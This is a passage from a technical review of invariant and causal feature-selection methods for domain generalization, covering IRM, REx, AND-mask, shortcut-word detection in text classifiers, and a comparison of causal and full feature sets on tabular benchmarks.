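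In simulations with six features and 4,000 examples per domain, subset search recovered an invariant set once it had more than four training domains. With more than five, it predicted about as well as a regression given the true causes. In another simulation, it usually kept non-causal features that had not changed between the training domains, even though they might change later.

Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, average over many subsets instead of choosing one. Their *stabilized regression* predicts

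$$\hat f(X) = \sum_S w_S\,\hat f^S(X^S),$$

where $\hat f^S$ is a regression on the subset *S* and the weights $w_S$ add up to 1. Subsets get large weights if their regressions vary little between domains and also predict well. Several subsets may be equally good, and Pfister and colleagues find that averaging over them works better in finite samples than searching for a single best one.

They call the ideal set of features the *stable blanket*. It includes the direct causes of *Y* and can also include effects of *Y*, such as *X*₃, as long as differences between domains don't disturb their relation to *Y*. They prove that a regression on this set has the lowest squared error among regressions that generalize to new domains. They applied the method to protein levels in the livers of mice on two diets, to separate genes with a fixed relation to a known cholesterol gene from genes whose relation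 depended on diet.

Their toy model shows why such a search is still needed when the data are pooled. As before, *X*₁ causes *Y* and *Y* causes *X*₂, but now each domain shifts *X*₂ by its own constant. If these constants have variance *V* across the training domains, the pooled regression gives *X*₂ a coefficient of 1/(2 + *V*). More varied domains make this coefficient smaller, but never zero. With *V* = 2 it is 0.25, so in a new domain where the shift is 10 above the training average, predictions are too high by 2.5 on average.

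If several subsets pass, a few labelled examples from the new domain may show which one to use. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this for linear regression. In its example, a model of skin cancer can use only the causes of the disease, or it can also use a symptom that may look different in a population with a different skin tone. The paper proves that choosing the best subset takes on the order of log(*M*)/Δ target labels, where *M* is the number of candidate subsets and Δ is how much larger the squared error of the other candidates is than that of the best one. With fewer labels, no method can reliably identify the better of two candidates. For the same Δ, choosing among a million subsets takes about 20 times as many labels as choosing between two.

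Kostin and colleagues also give two reasons why invariance-based methods often perform worse than pooled training on realistic benchmarks. The available domains usually don't determine the invariant set, and even when they do, the invariant features may predict poorly in the domain where someone uses the model.

### The cost of searching subsets

Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, and each added feature doubles the number. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues report that a full search took 0.067 seconds with six features and 1.57 seconds with ten. If each subset took as long as in the ten-feature search, a full search would take about 27 minutes with 20 features and about 19 days with 30. The 547 words in the university data have more than 10^164 subsets, which is too many to search in full.

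There are three common ways to shorten the search. The first is to consider only small subsets, but the university vocabulary still has about 27 million sets of at most three words. The second is to use the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and search only among the features it keeps. This preserves the guarantee of invariant causal prediction, at a slightly lower confidence level, as long as the lasso very probably keeps all the causes. The third is a greedy search, which adds or removes one feature at a time, keeping whichever change works best. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues ran one on 30 features in only 1.21 seconds, but a greedy search is not guaranteed to find an invariant set.

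Gu and colleagues study the problem of finding a non-empty set of features that has the same regression coefficients in two domains, with at least one coefficient different from zero. A proposed set is easy to check, but they prove that finding one is NP-hard, even for linear models with perfectly known covariances. A fast algorithm that worked in every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one, and would disprove the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The problem remains hard even when the domains differ enough to determine the invariant features.

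They also prove that, under the same conjecture, no fast method can guarantee even a reasonably accurate estimate of the invariant regression. This makes the problem harder than ordinary feature selection, where the lasso can predict well without finding exactly the right features. Earlier work from 2024 showed that finding invariant features need not take more data than ordinary regression, but the method with that guarantee uses exhaustive search. But NP-hardness proofs concern the worst case, and many real datasets may be easier.

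Their own faster method minimizes

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{e}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y^{(e)}-\beta^\top X^{(e)}\big)^2\Big] + \gamma\sum_j w_k(j)\,|\beta_j|.$$

The first term is the average squared error over the *d* domains. The second penalizes the coefficient $\beta_j$ of each feature according to $w_k(j)$, a bound on how much predictions vary between domains when the model includes that feature. With γ = 0, the method is pooled regression, and increasing γ moves it gradually towards the invariant solution. The setting *k* limits how much computation goes into the weights. A small *k* is enough if the features have a suitable simple structure, but the user can't know in advance whether they do.

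Unlike the penalty in FSUS, these weights measure variation in regressions that may include other features. For a few dozen features with unequal spreads, this comparison seems better, though it takes more computation.

### IRM, REx and AND-mask

With images, the inputs are pixels, and no subset of pixels corresponds to a shape or an organ. A neural network computes its own features from the pixels during training, so there is no fixed list of features to test. Several methods therefore change how the network is trained so that it learns stable features.

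Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed the best-known one, IRM, in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, in 2019. Searching directly for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain is impractical, so the usual version, IRMv1, minimizes

$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $R_e(f)$ is the average loss of model *f* in domain *e*, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty measures whether multiplying all the model's outputs by some number *w* other than 1 would reduce the loss in that domain. If a feature is more reliable in one domain than in another, larger outputs would usually reduce the loss in the first domain and smaller outputs would reduce it in the second, so the penalty is positive.

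Risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* in 2021, compares the losses themselves. Its simpler version minimizes

$$\sum_e R_e(f) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_d).$$

The name comes from the idea that differences between the training domains may grow in a new one. In the coloured digits described earlier, a classifier that uses colour misclassifies 10% of images in one training domain and 20% in the other. Continuing the trend gives 30% in a third domain, which is worse than the constant 25% error of a classifier that uses shape. If we use these error rates as the losses, the penalty makes REx select the shape classifier when λ exceeds 80.

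REx can penalize the correct regression when the label is noisier in some domains than in others. If *Y* = *X*₁ + noise, and the noise has variance 1 in one domain and 3 in another, the correct regression has unequal errors, and REx penalizes that difference. IRMv1 does not penalize this regression, because rescaling its predictions would not improve them in either domain.

AND-mask, from *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* by Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues in 2021, leaves the loss unchanged and alters the updates instead. Training adjusts each weight of a network according to a gradient, which indicates whether the loss would fall if the weight rose or fell. AND-mask computes the gradient $g_j^{(e)}$ of weight *j* separately in each domain and updates the weight only if

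$$\frac{1}{d}\left|\sum_e \mathrm{sign}\big(g_j^{(e)}\big)\right| \ge \tau.$$

If τ = 1, AND-mask updates a weight only when its gradients have the same sign in all domains. Suppose the gradients for one weight in four domains are 0.9, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. Their average is 0.15, so ordinary training would update the weight in the direction of the first domain's gradient, while AND-mask would leave it unchanged.

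The rule depends only on signs, so it detects reversals better than differences in strength. In both training domains of the coloured digits, colour usually matches the label, so both gradients initially push the model towards using it. In a model with colour as its only feature, AND-mask would stop increasing the weight once it reached the best value for the domain with the weaker link. Colour would still influence predictions considerably, so the model would fail in a new domain where the link is reversed. Signs can also agree by chance, and if the gradients were pure noise, the signs from four domains would all agree in one step out of eight. *SAND-mask* replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one that also considers whether the gradients are of similar size.

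### How many domains IRM needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) analyses a model with a binary label and both invariant and spurious features. When the learned features are linear combinations of these, IRM is guaranteed to exclude the spurious ones only if there are more training domains than spurious features.

Two spurious features can each vary across domains while their sum looks perfectly invariant. Suppose that for positive examples the features average 2 and 1 in domain A, and 1 and 2 in domain B. For negative examples the averages have the opposite sign. All the noise has variance 1, and the classes are equally common. Each feature alone predicts better in one domain than in the other, but their sum averages 3 for positives and −3 for negatives in both, so IRM will use the sum if it helps prediction. In a new domain where both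 features have reversed sign, the sum predicts the wrong class. A third training domain where the features average 2 and 2 for positives would show that the sum isn't invariant, because its average there is 4. In general, each additional domain rules out some combinations, but some remain unless the domains outnumber the spurious features.

For nonlinear features, they show that IRM can fail even with many domains. A network can use only the invariant features for inputs that resemble the training data and all features for other inputs. Its IRM penalty on the training domains is then close to zero, but in a domain that looks different, where IRM was supposed to help, it behaves like a network trained on pooled data in the ordinary way.

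*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) examines the gap between the idea of IRM and its usual implementation, IRMv1, which checks only whether rescaling the outputs would help, not whether some other classifier would be better. The paper shows that this check can fail on variants of the coloured digits, the example that originally motivated IRM. Suppose shape predicts the label correctly for 90% of images in every domain, while colour does so for 80% in one training domain, 75% in the other and 30% in a new one. With labels coded as 1 and −1 and unlimited data, the mean squared errors are as follows.

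| Predictor | Training domains | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Lowest error with an IRMv1 penalty of zero | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Shape only | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The predictor in the second row outputs 0.96 in the direction of the shape when colour agrees with it and only 0.29 when colour disagrees, so it relies on colour. Yet its penalty is zero, and IRMv1 selects it over the shape-only predictor because its training error is lower. In the new domain, it does worse than the predictor learned by pooled training.

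Adding more domains of this kind does not rule out the predictor, because its penalty is zero however often colour matches the label. The full version of IRM, which considers every possible classifier, needs only two domains here to rule out colour. On the standard coloured digits, where shape gives the correct label for only 75% of images, IRMv1 also selects shape, so its success on that dataset is weak evidence that it is reliable elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues add that IRM is very sensitive to sampling error.

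### Does a learned feature mean the same thing in every domain?

A word on a web page is the same word at every university, but it is less clear what a network's outputs have in common across domains. In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that a causal diagram of how the data arose does not carry over directly to learned features, because training uses the label to shape them. The features then depend on both the label and the spurious cue, so holding them fixed can create a correlation between the two. The caution is reasonable, but their main evidence is that pooled training fails on digits whose colour usually matches the label. The simpler explanation for that failure is that colour is a useful cue in the training data.

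Methods that look for invariance often require a learned feature to have the same distribution within each class in every training domain. In *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, Cheng and Li (2026) argue that meeting this requirement does not show that the feature represents the same thing in each domain, or that changing it would have the same effect.

A network's features are not unique. Suppose one network represents an image by two numbers, one for shape and one for colour, while another uses their sum and difference. With suitable classifiers, both make exactly the same predictions. But changing the first number alters only shape in the first network, and both shape and colour in the second. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether "the first feature" is causal without knowing what it represents.

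The mixture may also differ between domains. For example, an output that responds to small bright spots in an X-ray might detect metal markers at one hospital and calcified nodules at another. If both accompanied the diagnosis equally often, the output would look invariant, but it could fail at a third hospital that places its markers differently.

The objection seems logically correct, and it applies to measured features too. The token "19" could be a download time at one university and a room number at another. Cheng and Li do not measure how often this causes a problem in practice. Ordinary pooled training does not avoid the problem either.

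As a remedy, they divide the learned representation into segments and test each one on a trained classifier. First they replace the segment with one from another image and check whether a correct prediction becomes wrong. Then they keep the segment, replace everything else, and check whether the prediction stays correct. They rank segments by their worst results in any training domain and train a new classifier on the best few. They report better accuracy than IRM and several other methods on altered handwritten digits and on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

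This procedure doesn't fully answer Cheng and Li's own objection, because it works only if each segment already represents the same thing in every domain. They train the network to reconstruct images from the segments to encourage this, but their theorem assumes that the segments are aligned and that causal and spurious information are mostly in separate segments. The test also measures what the classifier uses, which may not be what determines the label. If a classifier recognizes a collapsed lung by the chest tube at every training hospital, replacing the tube's segment would make its predictions wrong, and keeping only that segment would leave them right. The tube would then score high, although it is the kind of stable shortcut they want to exclude.

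## Results on text: university web pages, reviews and biographies

Text avoids some of the difficulties of learned features because a word is a fixed input that anyone can inspect, count or delete. The most direct test of selecting features by comparing correlations also uses text. Garg and colleagues applied FSUS, which scores a word by its overall correlation minus a penalty for variation, to the task of telling faculty web pages from student web pages in university computer science departments.

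### The university experiment

Garg and colleagues trained on 711 pages from four universities and tested on 2,054 pages from 100 other universities. They kept the 547 words that occurred at least 50 times and recorded only which of these words each page contained.

| Source | Pages | Faculty pages | Share of the 547 words on an average student page | Share on an average faculty page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
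| Cornell | 162 | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Texas | 194 | 24% | 23% | 22% |
| Washington | 157 | 20% | 24% | 20% |
| Wisconsin | 198 | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| 100 test universities | 2,054 | 47% | 22% | 21% |

FSUS used α = 2, and the baseline chose the words with the strongest overall correlation. Garg and colleagues trained a decision tree, a logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier on each set of words. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives a page the label of the most similar training pages. They left all three at the software's default settings and measured the balanced error rate.

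They report that FSUS "generally outperformed" the baseline across classifiers and numbers of selected words. The preprint shows the error rates only as curves in a figure and doesn't include a number for the improvement. In their 2021 abstract, Garg and colleagues also claim better generalization without giving a number.

Garg and colleagues consider the data a worthwhile test partly because the share of faculty pages doubles in the test data, but this change alone doesn't affect the balanced error rate. A rise in balanced error at new universities has to come from words being more or less common within a class than they were in training.

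Page length is one possible source of such changes. At Wisconsin, the average faculty page contained about 159 of the 547 words and the average student page about 115. At Washington, the average faculty page contained about 109 and the average student page about 131. Even a common word unrelated to academic rank would therefore tend to correlate with faculty pages at Wisconsin and student pages at Washington. The effect is small, with correlations of about 0.08 and −0.04 for a word of average frequency, but it would apply to many words.

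Garg and colleagues also trained classifiers on one, two or three of the four training universities and tested them on the others. They again report better results with FSUS, but the leak described earlier may have affected these results. With only one university in the training data, there is no variation between universities to penalize, so FSUS and the baseline would have chosen the same words if the selection had used only that university. Any advantage for FSUS in that case would mean that the selection had also used the test universities.

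### The token "19"

The words "professor" and "journal" had some of the strongest correlations with faculty pages, while "student" and "19" had some of the strongest correlations with student pages. The correlation for "student" was about the same at all four universities, but the one for "19" varied widely.

Garg and colleagues later traced "19" to the download times in the page headers. Student pages from some universities had been downloaded around 7 pm (19:00).

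A data scientist would normally delete download times by hand, but has to know that the files contain them. The low score FSUS gave "19" shows that the comparison can find such features without anyone knowing this.

It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because Garg and colleagues don't report how much the token reduced it. To measure that, one could delete only "19", retrain the baseline and see how much of FSUS's advantage remains. If most of the advantage disappeared, removing the headers would have worked about as well as comparing universities.

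### How much the university results can support

The training data contained only about 154 faculty pages, between 31 and 47 from each university, so chance strongly influenced the FSUS penalties.

The test set is much larger. If the balanced error rate were about 20%, 2,054 independent pages would give a margin of error of about 1.7 points. But this margin accounts only for the choice of test pages. Training on four other universities might have led to different selected features and a different best method, and the text gives no confidence intervals or repeated runs to show how much the results depend on that choice.

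The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on all 547 words, so we don't know if either kind of selection was better than none. The experiment therefore gives some support to FSUS over ordinary selection when one has to limit the number of words, but only on one small dataset with four training domains.

### Finding shortcut words in reviews

Wang and colleagues applied a related idea to neural networks. They used BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapted to tasks such as separating positive from negative reviews. They search in three steps for words that the classifier relies on without good reason.

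1. Train the classifier on one dataset and compute an importance score for each word. The score averages BERT's attention weights, which indicate how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the review.
2. Run the same classifier on a second dataset, put the scores from both datasets on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract. Words that are important only in the first dataset become candidates.
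3. Replace each candidate with synonyms. If the classifier's accuracy hardly changes, remove the word from the list of suspects.

The last step is based on the assumption that replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change the prediction if the classifier has learned the word's meaning. When Wang and colleagues replaced "bread" with "loaf" in a complaint about a container that let bread go stale, the prediction changed from negative to positive. Replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" in a favourable review of a remote control changed the prediction to negative.

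Unlike FUD, this method compares how important a word is to a single classifier in each dataset, not how the word correlates with the label. The second step therefore needs no labels for the second dataset. But a classifier trained on film reviews may give a word just as much weight in restaurant reviews, even if the word is unrelated to the rating there. The word would then seem equally important in both datasets, and the second step would miss it. The step should work best for words that are rare in the second dataset, but these include legitimate domain-specific words such as "delicious".

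Wang and colleagues compared film reviews from the SST-2 collection with Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of kitchen products with Amazon reviews of electronics. Three people then read each suspected word in example sentences and counted it as a true shortcut if they decided it didn't determine the sentiment. The table shows how many of the top 50 words were true shortcuts after each step.

| Reviews | Importance alone | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
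|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1 (2%) | 2 (4%) | 16 (32%) |
| Yelp | 9 (18%) | 15 (30%) | 28 (56%) |
| Amazon kitchen | 39 (78%) | 50 (100%) | 50 (100%) |

For the film and restaurant reviews, most of the improvement came from the synonyms. Comparing datasets added only one true shortcut to the SST-2 list. Annotators judged that 48 of the 50 words on that list still determined the sentiment, so deleting all 50 would have removed mostly good features. The comparison helped more with kitchen reviews, where it raised the number of true shortcuts from 39 to 50. Many of the words there were brand names such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex".

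The annotators' question also makes the method look more successful than it is, because any neutral word counts as a shortcut, even if the classifier hardly uses it. The final SST-2 list included "recycled", "seal" and "sitcom", and the average importance of the confirmed shortcuts fell from 0.96 after the first step to 0.85 after the third. Some of the rise in precision may come from including less important words, which are more often neutral. Testing a list of randomly chosen words would have shown how large this effect is.

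The choice of importance score seems to matter less. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with integrated gradients, which measure a word's influence from the slope of the model's output, 34% of the top 50 words for SST-2 and 60% for Yelp were true shortcuts.

### Accuracy after masking the shortcuts

Wang and colleagues then masked the shortcuts, replacing them with a blank symbol, in the training data, in the test data, or in both. The accuracies in percent were as follows.

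| Training → test | No masking | Test data only | Training data only | Both | Change from masking training data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → kitchen | 87.43 | 87.50 | 87.72 | 87.76 | +0.29 |
| SST-2 → electronics | 84.30 | 83.96 | 84.13 | 83.74 | −0.17 |
| Kitchen → SST-2 | 71.45 | 71.56 | 72.82 | 72.82 | +1.37 |
| Kitchen → electronics | 98.22 | 98.07 | 98.60 | 98.62 | +0.38 |
| Electronics → SST-2 | 73.05 | 72.94 | 74.08 | 74.08 | +1.03 |
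| Electronics → kitchen | 98.79 | 98.77 | 98.79 | 98.80 | 0.00 |

Masking words in the training data raised accuracy by about half a point on average. Masking them only in the test data made almost no difference, probably because the classifier had already learned to rely on them and received nothing in their place.

The two largest gains are on SST-2. The reported accuracies are consistent with testing on the 872 sentences of its usual development set, which would mean that masking led to 12 more correct answers in one setting and 9 in the other. Retraining the same network from a different random start could produce a difference of this size. Wang and colleagues give one figure for each setting, without uncertainty intervals.

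The test from kitchen to electronics reviews isn't on an entirely new source either, because the researchers had used electronics reviews to find the kitchen shortcuts. They didn't look at the electronics labels, but even unlabeled reviews may not be available for an unseen domain.

Even a reliable gain would not show that comparing datasets caused it, because the procedure also used the synonym test and masked only words that had passed the annotators' check. Masking an equal number of neutral words chosen without any comparison would have separated the effect of the comparison from the effects of these other steps.

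On the kitchen reviews that contained shortcuts, the classifier trained on masked text corrected some of the original classifier's errors, which Wang and colleagues present as an improvement on difficult cases. But both classifiers were 99.15% accurate on these reviews overall, so the one trained on masked text must have made about as many new errors as it corrected.

### Surgeons and physicians

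Wang and colleagues also tested their method on biographies, where the task was to decide whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Earlier researchers had prepared these data so that a classifier could use gender as a shortcut, by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and of the male non-surgeons. They also listed gendered words, such as "she", "his" and "mr", that a classifier should not use.

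Six of the method's ten highest-ranked words were on this list, and nine of the twelve listed words were in the top 50. This is a useful check because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. But the paper names only one dataset of biographies, so it isn't clear what comparing datasets contributed here.

Masking had the following effects on accuracy in percent.

| Masking | Men | Women | Gap | Overall |
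|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| Test data only | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
| Training data only | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
| Both | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

Wang and colleagues describe the drop in the accuracy gap between men's and women's biographies, from 5.48 to 0.86 points, as a gain in fairness. The gap shrank almost entirely because accuracy fell by 7.1 points on women's biographies, compared with 0.8 points on men's. The overall error rate rose from 2.5% to 7.3%.

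The last row also casts doubt on the explanation. If the gap came from the masked words, hiding them in both training and testing should have removed most of it, but it fell only to 4.60 points. Three of the listed words were not in the top 50, and other words can also reveal a person's gender. The small gap in the third row probably comes more from the mismatch between masked training texts and unmasked test texts. Testing whether the classifier has stopped using gender would require biographies in which gender and occupation are unrelated.

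### Methods that use labelled words or a single dataset

One can also look for spurious words without a second dataset. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, start from the words with the largest weights in a logistic regression. For each sentence with such a word, they search for a sentence that lacks the word but has neighbouring words with a similar meaning. In film reviews, their program paired "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. If the labels often differ in this way, "refreshing" probably matters for the sentiment. When it paired "under the direction of spielberg" with "under the direction of kevin", both sentences were positive, which suggests that the name doesn't matter.

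They don't rely on these differences alone, because good matches are often unavailable. They also have people label a few hundred words as spurious or genuine, and train a second classifier to predict these labels from the differences and the quality of the matches. Its AUC was between 0.66 and 0.82 on four datasets. A version trained on words from another dataset scored between 0.70 and 0.74, so a user may not have to label words again for every new source.

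Deleting spurious words improved their results on some test sentences and worsened them on others, which an average can hide. They divided the test sentences into those where a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, such as a negative sentence about Spielberg, and those where it pointed to the right one. Deleting spurious words raised the AUC on the misleading sentences by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 points for reviews of Kindle books, but lowered it on the other sentences by about 20 points in both datasets. Overall performance declined because the misleading sentences were the smaller group.

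Whether deleting spurious words improves accuracy in a new domain therefore depends on how often those words would cause errors there. If Spielberg's next films are as popular as his earlier ones, a classifier that ignores his name loses useful information. Ignoring it improves accuracy only if the link between his name and a film's popularity weakens or reverses.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model before and after it is trained on a task. This basic idea requires neither labelled words nor a second dataset. In an artificial dataset, every Amazon review with the word "book" was positive and every review with "movie" was negative. The words closest to "movie" in the model's internal representation included "film" and "music" before training, and "flawed" and "disappointing"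 afterwards.

Chew and colleagues score this change by measuring how much more positive or negative a word's 100 nearest neighbours become. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the artificial data and 0.09 after training on ordinary data, while "film" scored 0.03 in both cases. This approach may help with local words that a comparison of datasets wrongly rejects, such as "delicious", which probably has positive neighbours from the start and so should score low. But the reported scores come from a second classifier trained on data without the artificial link, and someone with only a biased dataset doesn't have such data. A perfect link between a common word and the label is also much easier to detect than most real links.

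To prevent the problem, they limited how far training could change the original model. When they penalized changes in its outputs, the score of "movie" fell to 2.28. They report that accuracy was then almost the same on data with and without the spurious links.

### Estimated effects instead of correlations

A newer test on reviews ranks words by an estimate of their effect on the label. The method comes from Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Double Machine Learning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation*. For each word, it predicts the label from the other words and also predicts from them whether the word occurs. It then compares what these two predictions leave unexplained. If $\tilde Y_i$ is the unexplained part of the label of review *i* and $\tilde T_i$ the unexplained part of the word's occurrence, the estimated effect is

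$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \tilde T_i\,\tilde Y_i}{\sum_i \tilde T_i^2}.$$

If "Spielberg" correlates with good reviews mainly because it appears with "masterpiece", its estimated effect should be small. "Disentangled" refers to an extra step that tries to separate information about the word, information about the label and information relevant to both before making the predictions.

Xiang and colleagues used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with about 2,000 reviews and 400 features in each domain. For each domain, they selected the features with the largest estimated effects, trained a classifier on them and tested it on each of the other three domains, for a total of 12 tests.

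| Selection method | Average accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| New method with random forests | 75.0% | 1.92 |
| New method with neural networks | 74.6% | 1.92 |
| EAMB | 73.7% | 3.71 |
| CIFD | 73.6% | 3.79 |
| PCFS | 72.4% | 4.83 |
| CVS | 72.1% | 4.83 |
| DGBR | 62.6% | 7.00 |

By the paper's statistical test, two methods differ reliably only if their average ranks are more than 2.60 apart. The new method is better than the last three in the table by this standard, but not distinguishable from EAMB or CIFD, two earlier methods that also try to select causal features. The choice of domains mattered more than the choice among the better methods. For example, EAMB reached 80.9% from electronics to kitchen appliances but only 68.1% from electronics to books.

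The table doesn't include a classifier trained on all 400 features or one trained on the features with the strongest correlations, so it shows how these seven selection methods compare but not whether any of them helps.

The experiment also doesn't test whether the selected features are stable across source domains, although Xiang and colleagues describe them that way. Each selection used a single source, so there was no other source to compare it with. Adjusting for other words can't replace this comparison. For example, the token "19" would probably have kept a large estimated effect at the universities where it indicated student pages, because few other words on a page reveal when someone downloaded the page.

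### Evidence from language models

BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which Chew and colleagues used, are old and small by today's standards, so their accuracies don't show how much a current language model relies on single words.

Recent work on shortcuts in text mostly uses other methods. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) come closest to a comparison across domains. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, they tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on text with shortcuts from three origins: features that the label itself produces, hidden common causes, and biased selection of examples. They report that IRM rejected the shortcuts in every setting they tried, even when the domains differed little and many labels were wrong. This is more encouraging than the failures of IRM described earlier, but they created the shortcuts under controlled conditions. They also found that features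 with a real meaning require a carefully chosen penalty.

*UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose the shortcuts. The model reads batches of training texts without their labels and suggests patterns that recur but aren't necessary for the task. It also writes each pattern as a true-or-false test that a computer can run on any text. These tests would suit FUD well, since one could compute each test's correlation with the label in every domain. They would extend the comparison from single words to patterns such as the layout of a text.

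*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) examines how shortcuts work inside the model. It adds names to the training texts as artificial shortcuts and finds that certain attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between words, focus on these names and change the prediction. Switching those heads off greatly weakens the shortcut and has little effect on the rest of the classification.

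Feature selection has a more direct use in probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a language model's internal activity. A probe's inputs can come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports an attempt to make such probes generalize better by removing spurious features. The researchers used a language model, OpenAI's o1, to judge from written descriptions which of a probe's eight features were spurious. Keeping only the best feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for one dataset and 0.052 for another. The shift itself had lowered the AUC by much more, so the researchers concluded that spurious correlations were not the main reason the probes failed to generalize.

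*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested probes that detect whether a question is answerable. On the type of data used for training, the best single features reached about 80% accuracy, versus about 90% for an ordinary linear probe. On other datasets the results varied greatly. Some single features did well on a dataset about celebrities where the linear probe did badly, but good results on the training dataset didn't reliably show which features would generalize.

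Comparing datasets might help in that situation. One could score each feature on several datasets, keep the features that predict well on all of them, and test the selection on a dataset that wasn't used to make it. A brief search of work on language models and their probes found no study that did this. The search did not cover reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

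## Results on tabular data and images

Tabular data, such as survey answers and medical records, allow a much larger test than the text experiments. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, trained about 42,000 models on 16 prediction tasks. They compared models that use all available features with models that use only those they judged to be causes of the label. In every task, the models with all features did at least as well in new domains, within the margin of error, and usually better. This is strong evidence against dropping features on causal grounds, but it is only indirect evidence about FUD and FSUS, because Nastl and Hardt didn't select features by comparing correlations.

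### Sixteen tasks and three kinds of features

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a 2023 benchmark of tabular datasets with separate training and test domains. The labels include whether someone voted, is unemployed or has diabetes. Nastl and Hardt sorted each task's features into three categories by consulting published research and, for the intensive-care data, a medical practitioner.

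- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- *Arguably causal* features include all the causal ones, plus features that plausibly affect the label or that both affect it and respond to it.
- *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the label.

The table shows how many features fell into each category in three of the tasks.

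| Label | Test domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Diabetes | Racial groups not used in training | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | None |

The causal sets are very strict. For diabetes, the set contains education, past smoking, sex and marital status, but not body mass index, because treatment for diabetes can change a person's weight. For income, it contains age, sex, race and birthplace, but not education or occupation. The selection is strictest for hospital deaths, where the causal model uses an intensive-care patient's age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight to predict whether the patient will die, without any blood pressure readings or laboratory results.

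For each task and feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 types of model, or 23 if there were enough training domains for methods that compare them. They tried 50 settings for each type and kept the one with the best accuracy on separate data from the training domains. They then compared the feature sets using the model types with the best combinations of in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy. Only this last step used test results, which makes the best accuracies somewhat optimistic, but it treated all the feature sets the same way.

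### All features did better

Models with all features had the highest in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the error bars. The arguably causal features came second and the causal features last. In 7 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common label for everyone.

Nastl and Hardt plot the accuracies instead of listing them. The size of the advantage varies greatly between tasks. In the income plot, the axis for out-of-domain accuracy runs from about 60% to 80%. For diabetes, all the results lie within about 1.5 percentage points of each other, including the result of always predicting no diabetes.

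Causal features did not generally give a smaller shift gap either. The gap was clearly smaller with all features than with causal features in 7 tasks, and about the same with all features as with arguably causal features in 15 tasks. Causal features gave the smaller gap only for deaths in hospital, where the causal model predicted that every patient would survive. Its accuracy was 3.85 points lower on Medicare patients only because more of them died.

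As with the university pages, a change in the base rate alone can produce a shift gap. A model that always predicts "no diabetes" has a gap of −4.7 points, and the trained models all have gaps between roughly −4 and −5 points. Most of the loss in that task therefore probably comes from the higher rate of diabetes in the test domain, which feature selection cannot change. Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy and reached the same conclusions.

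In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy. In the unemployment task, the anti-causal features include the number of weeks a person worked in the past year. Nastl and Hardt call the improvement "astounding" because anti-causal features alone did no better in-domain than always predicting the more common label, and did extremely badly out-of-domain in two tasks.

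One likely reason is that a feature affects accuracy only when it changes the predicted label. Suppose 3% of people are unemployed, and two independent signs are each ten times as common among the unemployed as among everyone else. A person with one sign has a 24% chance of being unemployed, so the best prediction is still "employed". With both signs, the chance is 76%, so the best prediction becomes "unemployed". So a feature that seems useless alone can still improve a model that has other features.

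### What the comparison tests

The experiment tests whether features that experts consider causal generalize better than the full set, not whether features with similar correlations in several domains do. These can be different features, because a causal feature can have a different effect in each domain, and a feature caused by the label can have a very stable correlation with it.

The comparison also lacks a baseline with the same number of features, such as the 5 that correlate most strongly with the label. A model that uses only 5 of 7,491 features loses a great deal of information, regardless of how the 5 are chosen.

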